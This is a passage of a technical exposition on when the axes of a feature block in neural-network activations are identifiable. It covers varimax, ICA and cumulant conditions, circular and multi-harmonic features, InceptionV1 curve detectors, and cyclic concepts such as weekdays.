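Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion of 1958 made the search automatic. For $n$ coefficient vectors $z_i$ and a rotation $Q$, let $y_{i\ell}$ be coordinate $\ell$ of $Qz_i$. Varimax chooses the $Q$ that maximises

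$$v(Q) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{i\ell}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right]$$

The bracket is the variance of the squared coordinate, which is large when a coordinate is close to zero on most inputs and far from zero on a few. On whitened data the second term is 1 in every frame, so varimax maximises the sum of the kurtoses. Bing, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* that varimax then gives the same answer as quartimax, an older rotation method, and closely resembles the kurtosis version of FastICA.

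Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the factors, up to order and sign, if they are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. With unlimited data, this follows from the formula for the kurtosis of a mixture. After a rotation $Q$, the kurtoses add up to

$$3k + \sum_j (K_j - 3)\sum_i Q_{ij}^4$$

The squared entries in each column of $Q$ add up to 1, so the fourth powers of the entries add up to at most 1, and reach 1 only if the column has a single nonzero entry. Since every $K_j - 3$ is positive, the total is largest when $Q$ only reorders the factors and flips their signs. If every kurtosis is below 3, the true factors are at the minimum of varimax, by the same argument.

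Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recorded as the presence or absence of 102,660 words. Plotted in pairs, the principal components showed streaks at various angles, and varimax aligned the axes with these streaks. Before applying it, they removed 12 of the first 50 components because a few outlying articles dominated them. Analysts of activations should check for the same problem. Varimax's objective uses fourth powers, which magnify outliers, so a handful of extreme inputs can determine an axis.

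Without centring, factors with nonzero means are generally not orthogonal, so no rotation can recover them. But centring shifts a sparse factor's zeros to some other value. Rohe and Zeng find the rotation on centred data and then add the rotated mean back, so that zero again means the factor is absent.

### How sparse and how many samples

Rohe and Zeng also prove that a factor has kurtosis above 3 if it is zero more than 5/6 of the time, provided it is not always zero and has a finite fourth moment. This links Thurstone's sparsity to the condition varimax needs.

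For a factor with mean zero, a threshold of 2/3 is enough. To see why, suppose the factor is nonzero with probability $p$, and let $m_2$ and $m_4$ be the averages of its square and fourth power when it is nonzero. Its kurtosis is $p\,m_4/(p\,m_2)^2$. Since $m_4$ is at least $m_2^2$, the kurtosis is at least $1/p$.

A factor that is never negative can need more zeros, because its mean is not zero. For example, a factor that equals 1 on a quarter of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of only 2.33, while one that equals 1 on a fifth of inputs has a kurtosis of 3.25.

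When the kurtosis is only slightly above 3, varimax needs a lot of data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study $k$ independent factors with the same kurtosis $K$, zero third moments and light tails. They prove that varimax recovers the rotation if the number of samples $n$ exceeds a constant times the larger of

$$\frac{k\log n}{(K-3)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k^2\log^2 n}{K-3}$$

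Han and Zhang do not specify the constant, so the result shows how the required sample size grows but not its actual value. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the distance between $K$ and 3 quadruples the first expression and doubles the second. They leave open whether varimax needs this many samples as $K$ approaches 3.

They do prove that varimax fails if $n$ is below the order of $k^2$. With so few samples, about half of a frame's axes can point roughly at individual data points. Each data point has length about $\sqrt{k}$, so each such axis adds about $k^2$ to the sum of fourth powers, and together these axes can outweigh the advantage of the true axes.

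In a block of two or three dimensions, $k^2$ is small, and the main concern is a kurtosis close to 3. For Gaussian data, the standard error of the sample kurtosis is about $\sqrt{24/n}$. With 2,400 samples, it is about 0.1, so a true kurtosis of 3.1 would be hard to tell from 3.

The search can also stop at the wrong axis. Rohe and Zeng's guarantee applies to the frame with the best overall score, but Bing and colleagues show that the criterion for a single axis also has stationary points at equal mixtures of two or more factors. Their method finds one axis at a time from different starting points. They prove that it reaches a factor's axis if it starts close enough to that axis and clearly closer to it than to any other. In a two-dimensional block, the analyst can avoid the problem by scoring every angle from 0 to 90 degrees.

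### Coordinates that switch on together

Independence is a strong assumption for the coordinates within a feature block, because the whole block is inactive on most inputs. If the analyst keeps those inputs in the data, the coordinates are all zero on the same inputs, which generally makes them dependent.

The zeros also raise the kurtosis in every direction. Each coordinate of a uniform circle has a kurtosis of 1.5. If the circle is active on a tenth of inputs and the block is zero on the others, the kurtosis rises to 15, however the axes are rotated. High kurtosis is therefore evidence for an axis only if it is higher along that axis than in nearby directions.

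Leaving out the inactive inputs brings the circle's kurtosis back to 1.5 but introduces a smaller problem. Block-sparse featurizers usually switch a block off when its coefficient vector is short, and excluding those vectors makes independent coordinates somewhat dependent.

Even when a feature is active, its strength may vary and scale all its coordinates together. Mesters and Zwiernik describe this as a common variance model, in which the coefficient vector is $\tau\eta$, where $\eta$ has independent entries and $\tau$ is a random positive number independent of $\eta$. As in the financial model of Chen and colleagues, the coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent. Comon's theorem therefore does not apply, although the axes of $\eta$ may still be identifiable.

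### Zero patterns in higher cumulants

If coordinates are independent, every cumulant that mixes different coordinates is zero. Mesters and Zwiernik study how many of these zeros are needed to fix the axes. In two dimensions there are five fourth cumulants. For whitened data, three of them are

$$\kappa_{1111} = E[z_1^4] - 3, \qquad \kappa_{1112} = E[z_1^3 z_2], \qquad \kappa_{1122} = E[z_1^2 z_2^2] - 1$$

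and swapping the coordinates gives $\kappa_{2222}$ and $\kappa_{1222}$.

Mesters and Zwiernik prove that the axes are identifiable up to permutation and sign if, for some order $r \geq 3$, all mixed cumulants are zero and at most one coordinate has a zero cumulant of that order. This holds regardless of the cumulants of other orders.

Their proof collects the cumulants into a polynomial, $\kappa_1 x_1^r + \kappa_2 x_2^r$ in two dimensions, where $\kappa_j$ is the order-$r$ cumulant of coordinate $j$. The mixed cumulants are zero exactly when the polynomial's mixed second derivatives are zero. A rotation that mixes the two coordinates can preserve this only if the two remaining second derivatives are equal, which means that

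$$\kappa_1 x_1^{r-2} = \kappa_2 x_2^{r-2}$$

for all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. When $r = 2$, the variables disappear and the equation holds whenever the variances are equal, as they always are after whitening. When $r$ is 3 or more, it can hold only if both cumulants are zero. This is why higher moments can determine axes that covariance cannot.

The common variance model usually makes $\kappa_{1122}$ nonzero. Mesters and Zwiernik therefore also consider a weaker pattern, in which a cumulant can be nonzero if every coordinate appears in it an even number of times. In two dimensions, this pattern still fixes the axes if $\kappa_{1111}$ and $\kappa_{2222}$ differ. For the common variance model, this requires the two entries of $\eta$ to have different fourth moments. If at least one entry is skewed, third cumulants determine the axes without this condition, because the mixed third cumulants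 remain zero under a shared scale.

Ribot and colleagues study pairwise mean independence, which is weaker still because it lets one coordinate affect how spread out another is. Mesters and Zwiernik give an example from economics, where theory suggests that demand and supply shocks should not predict each other but does not usually restrict how their sizes are related.

At fourth order, pairwise mean independence requires $\kappa_{1112}$ and $\kappa_{1222}$ to be zero. In three or more dimensions, it allows cumulants such as $\kappa_{1123}$ to be nonzero, but the even pattern does not.

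As axis 1 turns towards axis 2, the kurtosis along it changes at a rate of $4\kappa_{1112}$. If $\kappa_{1112}$ is zero, axis 1 points in a direction where the kurtosis is stationary, for example at a maximum or minimum. Pairwise mean independence requires both axes to point in stationary directions.

This also explains why no weaker condition of this kind usually fixes the axes, a result Ribot and colleagues proved. Suppose the analyst requires only that axis 2 point in a direction where the kurtosis is stationary. The kurtosis always has a maximum and a minimum as the direction turns, and axis 2 could point along either. For most distributions these two directions are not perpendicular, so they give two different frames.

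Even when all the requirements are met, fourth cumulants cannot fix the axes if two coordinates have the same kurtosis, as in the earlier square example. Third cumulants fix the axes if and only if at most one coordinate has a third cumulant of zero, so they can work even when two skewed coordinates have identical distributions.

An axis can be identifiable without being a separate part of the feature. In one of Ribot and colleagues' examples, coordinate 1 is a standard Gaussian $z_1$ and coordinate 2 is $(z_1^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so all the points lie on a parabola. The fourth cumulants identify both axes, even though coordinate 1 completely determines coordinate 2.

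### Simulations of the weaker condition

Ribot and colleagues compared a search for mean independence, which looks for the fourth-order zeros, with three algorithms that look for independence, including FastICA and JADE. They blended two planar distributions, one with independent coordinates and one on a diamond whose coordinates are mean independent but not independent. In medians over 100 runs of a million samples each, the search for mean independence recovered the axes at every blend, while the other algorithms recovered them only when the diamond's weight was below about 0.6. Above that weight, the axes that made the coordinates closest to independent were no longer the true ones.

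The number of random starts the search needed grew roughly as $10^{k-2}$ in $k$ dimensions, from about 10 in three dimensions to 1,000 in five. With 25 starts, it failed in five dimensions and above. The search is manageable for most feature blocks, but not for a whole activation space.

They also analysed 91,648 recordings of brain activity from 64 electrodes, which they reduced to five principal components. They measured misfit as the size of the fourth cumulants that should be zero, divided by the size of all fourth cumulants. For mean independence, the misfit fell from 0.50 along the principal components to 0.09 in the best frame. For independence, no algorithm got below 0.54, so none found nearly independent coordinates.

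The gap between 0.09 and 0.54 is partly due to independence being a stricter condition than mean independence. Of the 70 distinct fourth cumulants in five dimensions, mean independence sets 20 to zero, while independence sets 65 to zero.

### Four points on a square

The criteria can disagree even on noiseless data with an obvious shape. Consider again the four equally likely points (±1, ±1). In the frame parallel to the sides, the coordinates are two independent random signs, each with a kurtosis of 1. If the frame turns by an angle $\theta$, the formula for mixtures gives both new coordinates a kurtosis of

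$$3 - 2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta) = 1 + \sin^2 2\theta$$

| | Parallel to the sides (0°) | In between (22.5°) | Through the corners (45°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of each coordinate | ±1 | ±0.54, ±1.31 | 0, ±1.41 |
| Kurtosis of each coordinate | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Varimax criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $\kappa_{1122}$ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| $\kappa_{1112}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

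Varimax selects the axes through the corners. On these axes, each coordinate is zero half the time, and exactly one is nonzero on any input. The varimax objective is lowest in the frame where the coordinates are independent. This is consistent with Rohe and Zeng's theorem, which requires independent factors with a kurtosis above 3.

Only the axes parallel to the square's sides give independent coordinates, with zero mutual information between them. An algorithm that searches for kurtosis far from 3 finds the same axes, because kurtosis is 1 along them and 2 along the diagonals.

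Mean independence holds in both frames. The fourth-order cumulants that it sets to zero also vanish in both, because the kurtosis is stationary at 0 and at 45 degrees. To exclude the frame through the corners, the analyst would also have to require $\kappa_{1122}$ to be zero.

Inactive inputs can reverse the result. If the block is active with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, both kurtoses increase by a factor of $1/p$. At $p = 0.1$ they are 10 parallel to the sides and 20 through the corners. The algorithm that picks the directions with kurtosis farthest from 3 therefore selects the corners, as it does for any $p$ below 0.5. An analyst could report different axes for the same feature just because the dataset includes or omits inputs where the feature is absent.

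Axes parallel to the sides of the square suit a block that records two unrelated yes-or-no properties, and axes through the corners suit one that records four mutually exclusive states. Both frames are valid, because the two descriptions generate the same four points with the same probabilities.

### Axes that change between samples

All of these algorithms return axes even if the block has none. In an isotropic block, the coordinate along every direction has the same distribution and therefore the same entropy, a fact Szabó and colleagues use in their proof. The sum of entropies that ICA minimises is then the same in every frame.

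In a finite sample the scores differ slightly by chance, and the algorithm returns whichever frame scores best. With 10,000 random points from a uniform circle, the sum of the two kurtoses typically stays within about 0.01 of 3 as the frame turns. For the square, the sum varies between 2 and 4.

Restarting the search on the same data does not reveal this problem. In the circle sample, the sum of kurtoses typically has one peak per quarter turn, so every restart finds the same axes up to order and sign. Restarts are useful for checking whether the search gets stuck at a local optimum.

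To test whether the axes are real, the analyst has to compare axes found in different samples. The best way is to split the data into two halves with no inputs in common. Bootstrap samples are less reliable because they are all drawn from the same dataset and share its accidental unevenness, which makes their axes agree more than axes from independent samples would.

Before comparing two frames, the analyst should match their axes up to order and sign. Two frames in a plane can then differ by at most 45 degrees, and random ones differ by 22.5 degrees on average. An average difference of 20 degrees is therefore only slightly better than chance.

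In larger blocks, the axes are worth comparing one at a time. If a three-dimensional block has three independent coordinates, one non-Gaussian and two Gaussian, the non-Gaussian axis should stay in place while the two Gaussian axes rotate freely within their plane.

Scrambled data provide a baseline for the score. The analyst applies a separate random rotation to each coefficient vector, which preserves the vectors' lengths but removes any preferred direction from the data, and then repeats the whole search. If the real data score no higher than the scrambled data, the search provides no evidence of axes.

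Axes may also be unstable because the sample is too small, especially if the kurtosis is close to 3. More data can distinguish this case from an isotropic plane. In Ribot and colleagues' simulations, the error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if the axes are real, quadrupling the sample should reduce the disagreement between its two halves by about 50%. In an isotropic plane, the disagreement would stay near 22.5 degrees regardless of sample size.

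## Reading a continuous circle

When coefficient vectors fill a circle evenly, searches for independent or sparse coordinates score every frame equally. An analyst can still learn a good deal from the circle, such as how far apart two inputs lie around it, but it is difficult to distinguish facts about the circle from choices made in describing it.

### What the shape determines

Rotations are the only ambiguity when the frame is orthonormal, meaning that its directions are perpendicular and of length one. Of the three featurizer designs that Fel and colleagues tested, only one forces the directions within a block to be orthonormal. In the other two, the learned coefficients can differ from orthonormal coordinates by any invertible matrix, which may stretch or shear the block as well as rotate it.

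If the analyst knows that the true coefficients lie on a circle centred on zero, this larger freedom shrinks to rotations. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ sends the circle to itself. Then $Az$ is as long as $z$ for every $z$ on the circle and, by scaling, for every other vector too. Hence

$$z^\top A^\top A z = z^\top z \quad \text{for all } z$$

Two symmetric matrices that agree in this way are equal, so $A^\top A$ is the identity and $A$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. An invertible 2 × 2 matrix has four free numbers. The circle fixes three of them: the overall scale (if the analyst knows the radius), the relative scale of the two axes, and the angle between them. The rotation angle remains free.

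The circle also determines its own centre, because any map $z \mapsto Az + b$ that sends the circle to itself must have $b = 0$. The map sends the opposite points $z$ and $-z$ to $b + Az$ and $b - Az$, which are equally far from zero only if $b$ is perpendicular to $Az$. This must hold for every $z$ on the circle, and only $b = 0$ satisfies it.

Two choices stay free: the phase (which point counts as zero degrees) and the direction of travel (whether angles increase clockwise or anticlockwise). Neither affects the angle between two points, so it can be a fact about the block that two inputs are 50 degrees apart, but whether an input is at 90 degrees depends on the frame.

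All this assumes that the shape is a circle. Suppose the coefficients instead lie on the ellipse $(2\cos t, \sin t)$. Halving the first coordinate produces a circle, but a suitable linear map turns any ellipse into a circle, so the result is no evidence that the feature was circular and had been distorted. The rescaling also changes the angles. Seen from the centre, the points at $t = 0$ and $t = 45°$ are 27 degrees apart on the ellipse and 45 degrees apart on the circle.

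The analyst can measure roundness in the original activation space, where the featurizer's choice of coefficients has no effect. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) does this for the embeddings of a small network that fits its training data from the start but needs about 2,000 steps to generalise. At each frequency, the embeddings trace an ellipse $p\cos t + q\sin t$, which is a circle exactly when the vectors $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and equally long. In the run examined, $p$ and $q$ approached this condition during training, a change that rescaling every ellipse to a circle would have hidden.

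Whitening is a poor way to restore a circle, because variances depend on where the points cluster as well as on the shape. If points cluster on two opposite sides of a circle, so that the variances are 0.65 and 0.35, whitening turns it into an ellipse with an aspect ratio of 1.36. Fitting an ellipse to the outline avoids this error.

### Principal components of an evenly filled circle

Let $z = (r\cos t, r\sin t)$, with $t$ uniform. The averages of $\cos^2 t$ and $\sin^2 t$ are both one half, and the average of $\cos t \sin t$ is zero, so the covariance matrix is

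$$E[zz^\top] = \frac{r^2}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is $r^2/2$ in every direction, so principal component analysis has no first axis to find.

The software still returns two axes, which depend on the average of the vectors $(\cos 2t_i, \sin 2t_i)$ over the sample. Apart from a tiny correction for the sample mean, the first principal axis points at half the angle of this average, and the two variances differ by $r^2$ times the length of the average. On an even circle the true average is zero, so the sample average is only sampling noise. With 10,000 points, the first component typically explains about 50.4% of the variance and the second 49.6%.

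More data would shrink this gap but would not determine which way the axes point. Rotating the whole sample by any angle gives an equally probable sample and rotates its axes by the same angle, so the first axis is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the sample size.

Nearly equal variances cause a similar problem. *Testing for Principal Component Directions under Weak Identifiability* (Paindaveine, Remy and Verdebout, 2017) studies Gaussian data in which one direction has slightly more variance than the rest. If the relative difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ or faster as the sample size $n$ grows, the sample axis does not converge to the true one. With 10,000 activations, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 1%, so an analyst should distrust axes whose variances differ by only one or two per cent.

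A significance test may not reveal the problem. Paindaveine and colleagues examined a standard test of whether the first axis points in a given direction, designed to reject a correct direction 5% of the time. When the variance difference was much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the test rejected the correct direction 32.7% of the time in two dimensions and more than 92% of the time in ten. An alternative test from Hallin, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2010) still rejected it only 5% of the time.

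### Uneven density around the circle

If the points fill some parts of the circle more densely than others, the density may fix the phase. Its harmonics show how far. For each whole number $m$, define

$$c_m = E\left[e^{imt}\right]$$

The magnitude of the complex number $c_m$ measures how strongly the density varies $m$ times per turn, and its angle gives the position of the $m$ peaks. Turning the circle by an angle $\alpha$ multiplies $c_m$ by $e^{im\alpha}$. The density stays the same only if $m\alpha$ is a whole number of turns for every harmonic $m$ present, so the number of possible phases is the greatest common divisor of those values of $m$.

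A density with one broad peak has a first harmonic, which fixes the phase completely. A density with only a second harmonic has two identical peaks on opposite sides, so two phases remain possible, half a turn apart. If a density has both a second and a third harmonic, only one phase is possible, because 2 and 3 have no common divisor above 1.

The direction of travel is harder to determine because a density with a single harmonic is unchanged by reflection through one of its peaks. Doing so requires at least two harmonics that share no mirror symmetry. For example, if the first harmonic peaks at 0 degrees and the second at 45 and 225 degrees, the only reflection that preserves the first moves the peaks of the second to −45 and 135 degrees.

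| Harmonics of the density | Turns that leave it unchanged | Reflections that leave it unchanged | Principal axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | Arbitrary |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Arbitrary |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Determined |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Arbitrary |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Arbitrary |
| 2 and 3, with a common mirror | 1 | 1 | Determined |
| 1 and 2, without a common mirror | 1 | 0 | Determined |

The last column assumes that the analyst measures positions from the circle's centre. Then $E[(z_1 + iz_2)^m] = r^m c_m$, so harmonic $m$ first appears in moments of order $m$. Principal components use only the covariance, which is a moment of order two, so they detect only the second harmonic. For example, three equal clusters a third of a turn apart have the same covariance as an evenly covered circle.

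Kurtosis is similarly insensitive to some harmonics. If the second harmonic is absent, the kurtosis along a direction at angle $\alpha$ is $1.5 + 0.5\,|c_4|\cos 4(\alpha - \alpha_0)$, where $\alpha_0$ is the position of a fourth-harmonic peak. Varimax and kurtosis-based ICA therefore respond only to the fourth harmonic on such a circle. The four corners of a square are the extreme case, with $|c_4| = 1$, and the formula gives kurtosis from 1 to 2, as before.

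Subtracting the mean can introduce a misleading axis when points are spread unevenly around a circle. Suppose the density at angle $t$ on a circle of radius one is proportional to $1 + 0.4\cos t$. The mean is then (0.2, 0), while the centre is (0, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves a variance of 0.46 along the direction of the peak and 0.50 across it, so the first principal axis is at right angles to the direction of the densest part of the circle. The analyst should instead subtract the centre of a fitted circle.

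Even a weak second harmonic can give reproducible axes if the sample is large. With $|c_2| = 0.1$ and 10,000 points, the typical error in the first axis is about 2 degrees. With $|c_2| = 0.01$ and the same number of points, the signal is about as large as the noise.

A reproducible phase may still reflect the dataset rather than the network. If a collection of photographs contains mostly upright objects, some orientations will be more common than others whatever the network does. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, treat uneven coverage as a nuisance. In their study of how language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere, they give less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky. The same weighting on a circle would even out the density and remove the phase that the density had fixed. An analyst who uses the densest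 point to name a position should therefore check whether the name still applies on a differently sampled dataset.

### Curves with several harmonics

Circular features often bend out of their plane. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* for a simple class of word embeddings, assuming that how often two words occur together depends only on their distance around a cycle. Each principal component of the embeddings is then a sine or cosine of position, and the sine and cosine of each frequency have equal variance. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, higher frequencies have smaller amplitudes.

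The simplest such curve with two harmonics is

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ a\cos 2t,\ a\sin 2t)$$

with $t$ uniform and $a$ positive. As $t$ makes one turn, the point goes once around a circle in the first plane and twice around a circle in the second.

Adding a constant $s$ to $t$ rotates the first plane by $s$ and the second by $2s$. This only moves points along the curve, so the distribution stays the same and the data cannot determine a starting point. The data also cannot determine the direction of travel, because replacing $t$ with $-t$ flips only the second axis of each plane.

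No other rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. Rotations preserve distances along the curve, and $x(t)$ moves at the constant speed $\sqrt{1 + 4a^2}$, so a rotation that maps the curve to itself must send $t$ to $s + t$ or $s - t$ for some $s$. Rotations in four dimensions have six free angles, and the curve determines all but one of them. For example, rotating only the second plane changes the distribution.

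The relative phase of the harmonics is fixed in this sense, but its numerical value depends on the frames. An analyst who finds $a\cos(2t + 40°)$ in the second plane can remove the 40 degrees by rotating that plane's frame. Once the first plane's frame is chosen, only one frame of the second plane gives the standard form above. If the analyst chooses the second plane's frame first, two frames of the first plane give that form, and they differ by half a turn.

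In embeddings built from Wikipedia text, Storan and colleagues found the months of the year on one circle for the first harmonic and another for the second. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second, where even spacing would give 30 and 60. To compare the embeddings with their theory, they rotated each plane separately to align it. The average cosine similarity was then 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels. Aligning the planes separately is legitimate here because the theory predicts the circles but not the axes that software returns for each plane.

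In multireference alignment, a closely related problem in signal processing, an analyst has many noisy copies of a signal, each shifted by an unknown amount. *Bispectrum Inversion with Application to Multireference Alignment* (2017) estimates the size of each harmonic from second-order statistics. These contain no phases, so the method gets the phases from the bispectrum, a third-order statistic that shifts do not affect. *Multireference Alignment using Semidefinite Programming* (2013) describes how the analyst can recover all the other phases after choosing one for the first harmonic.

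### Separating the planes

Principal components can separate the two planes when their variances differ. For $a = 0.5$, the four variances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The first two components span the first plane and the last two span the second, but sampling noise sets the angle of the axes within each plane.

Those angles can change the plots considerably. Plotting component 1 against component 3 gives the curve $(\cos u,\ 0.5\cos(2u + \delta))$, where $\delta$ depends on the two arbitrary angles. The curve is an arc of a parabola when $\delta$ is 0 and a figure of eight when $\delta$ is 90 degrees. Analysts using different samples from the same block could get either plot.

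When $a = 1$, all four variances are equal, and each principal component can mix both harmonics. Whitening makes the variances equal for every $a$. *The Algebraic Boundary of SO(2)-Orbitopes* (2011) notes, in more general terms, that an invertible linear map can turn any curve of this kind into any other with the same frequencies. The amplitude $a$ is therefore meaningful only if the analyst preserves the original lengths.

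Equal variances also occur in trained networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examined networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. In one architecture, the first four principal components of a cluster of first-layer neurons each explained about 25% of the variance. The points formed a torus, the surface that two separate angles $t$ and $u$ trace out. An ideal torus $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos u, \sin u)$ with independent uniform angles has the same covariance as the two-harmonic curve with $a = 1$, although the torus has two free angles and the curve has one.

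Third moments distinguish the two shapes. The average of $x_1^2 x_3$ is $a/4$ on the curve and 0 on the torus. Third moments can also find the planes of the curve without knowing the frame in advance. Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent draws from the block, and compute the matrix

$$M = E\left[(x^\top y)^2\, x y^\top\right]$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are $a^2/4$ for both directions in the first plane and $a^2/8$ for both directions in the second. These differ when $a \neq 0$, so the eigenvectors of $M$ separate planes that principal components cannot. For a curve with harmonics 1 and 3, every third moment is zero, so the analyst has to use fourth moments.

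### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Fel and colleagues found a curve with several harmonics in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues had described neurons in its early layers that respond to curved lines, each over its own range of orientations. Sparse autoencoders later split the orientations into similarly narrow ranges. When Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks, a single block was active at every orientation.

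They then showed the network synthetic curves at orientations from 0 to 360 degrees and split the block's contribution into harmonics. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first harmonic distinguishes all orientations, the second has the same value for curves 180 degrees apart, and the third has the same value for curves 120 degrees apart.

Any closed curve is a sum of harmonics, so finding some variance in the second and third harmonics proves little. Fel and colleagues compared the block with a null baseline. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal total variance, drawn independently at each of 1,800 orientations, and passed the result through the same block. The block was active throughout, so it acted as a linear map and could not create harmonics by switching on and off.

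| Share of variance (%) | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Contribution of the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic plus noise, after the block | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third harmonics are 470 and 314 times the baseline, and the input contains even more of both. They clearly come from the network, not from noise or the featurizer.

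However, almost any smooth curve other than a perfect circle would exceed this baseline, because the noise spreads its variance over about 900 harmonics. The fourth harmonic also exceeds it, by a factor of about 180, but Fel and colleagues assign it no separate role.

Higher harmonics can arise without serving a separate purpose. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) study populations in which each neuron responds most to one preferred angle. If the neurons' response curves have the same shape and their preferred angles are evenly spaced, the principal components are again sines and cosines. For Gaussian response curves with a width of $\sigma$ turns, the variance of harmonic $p$ is proportional to $e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2p^2}$. Narrow curves therefore produce many harmonics, even though the population encodes a single angle.

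The curve detectors in InceptionV1 resemble such a population. Gaussian response curves alone don't explain the measured shares. A width of 36 degrees would roughly match the ratio of the first two harmonics, but it would put only about 3% of the variance in the third, where the block has 12%. Response curves with sharper edges would have stronger high harmonics. A more demanding baseline would simulate detectors with realistic response curves and compare their shares with the measured shares.

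There is better evidence that the network uses the second harmonic separately. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that the responses of some families of curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees. Such a response can contain only even harmonics, and Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read the second. They cite no comparable neurons for the third.

The experimenters set the phase using labels: they know the orientation of each synthetic curve, so they can mark 0 degrees on the block's circle and say which way the angle increases. They could not have determined either from the density of the points, because they sampled all orientations evenly.

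### Reading a block by its principal components

Fel and colleagues recommend using the length of a block's coefficient vector to measure how strongly the feature is present, and the block's principal components to locate the activation within the feature. They describe the resulting coordinates as "the concept's factors of variation in decreasing order of salience".

The length works well for an ideal circle or two-harmonic curve, because every point has the same length, so changes in length reflect only strength. Principal components improve on the arbitrary axes from training because they at least depend on the data, and they are informative when the variances differ clearly. In the curve block, if each harmonic traces a round circle in its own plane, the first three harmonics have variance shares of about 29%, 9% and 6% per axis. These gaps are large enough for principal components to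 separate the planes, given a reasonable sample.

Within each plane, following the recommendation gives arbitrary axes if orientations are evenly distributed. If they are uneven, it may give reproducible axes that reflect the mix of images. The order of the components does not identify separate factors in either case. The first three harmonics of the curve block fill six dimensions, but all six coordinates are functions of orientation alone, so the components do not represent six different variables.

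Fel and colleagues also use the first three components as the red, green and blue values of a colour map. For an evenly sampled curve block, red and green would span the first plane, while blue would follow an arbitrary direction in the second. Blue might peak at 0 and 180 degrees in one sample and at 90 and 270 in another. Similar orientations would still get similar colours, so the map would show that the block varies smoothly, but the blue channel alone would have no fixed meaning.

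Steering can use positions instead of axes. In experiments with the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues fitted a flexible grid to the points inside a block and generated an image at each grid position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images, although Fel and colleagues note that the grid's axes are not interpretable.

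## Reading a cycle of discrete points

Many cyclic concepts, such as the day of the week or the month, take only a few values. If each value has its own position, the block contains a few separate points instead of an evenly filled circle. In the ideal case, the $n$ points are equally likely and are the vertices of a regular polygon, evenly spaced around a unit circle centred on zero.

### The symmetry group of a polygon

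A rotation leaves this distribution unchanged if it moves every point onto one of the points. We can count these rotations by following two neighbouring points. The first can move to any of the $n$ positions, and the second must then move to one of the two positions next to it, because rotations preserve distances. The two neighbours span the plane, so their new positions determine the rotation. There are therefore at most $2n$ such rotations, and the $n$ turns by multiples of $360°/n$ and the $n$ reflections account for all of them.

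For seven points, these are the 14 rotations in the earlier table. Each mirror line passes through one point and the middle of the opposite gap.

Data points at the corners of a heptagon single out seven directions, while points spread evenly around a circle single out none. An analyst can write the seven directions as vectors in activation space without choosing axes for the plane.

### Seven directions are not a basis

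The two vectors of an orthogonal basis are perpendicular, but no two points of a regular heptagon lie in perpendicular directions from its center. If the first axis goes through Monday, the second points three quarters of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday, where there is no data. Tuesday and Sunday both have the coordinate 0.62 along the Monday axis, so you can't distinguish them by this coordinate alone.

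Any other day would serve equally well as the first axis. With seven choices of day and two possible signs for the second axis, 14 frames are tied for best, one for each member of the symmetry group, so the choice among them is a convention.

A cycle of $n$ evenly spaced points contains perpendicular pairs only if $n$ is a multiple of four. With twelve months, January and April are perpendicular, as are February and May, and March and June. These three pairs work equally well as axes, so the data don't determine which to use.

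An analyst could instead treat the seven directions as seven separate features, exactly one of which is active at a time. This description is natural, but choosing it requires a preference for sparsity. The seven vectors sum to zero, so adding the same number to all seven coefficients leaves the activation unchanged.

### What labels add

An analyst who knows only which way the calendar runs around the polygon can rule out the reflections, but seven turns remain. If they instead know only which point is Monday, the only remaining ambiguity is a reflection that swaps Tuesday with Sunday, and identifying a second day removes it.

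Labels identify each point but don't determine the axes. A rule such as "Monday is at 0 degrees and angles increase towards Tuesday" is reproducible because it refers to days rather than to the software's output, but a rule that starts from Sunday would be just as good.

We can also use labels to tell which harmonic a plane carries. In a plane with the second harmonic, each day is two steps around the circle from the previous day instead of one. The seven days again form a regular heptagon, but their order around it is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Without labels, this heptagon looks the same as the one in calendar order.

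### Moments below order n match the circle

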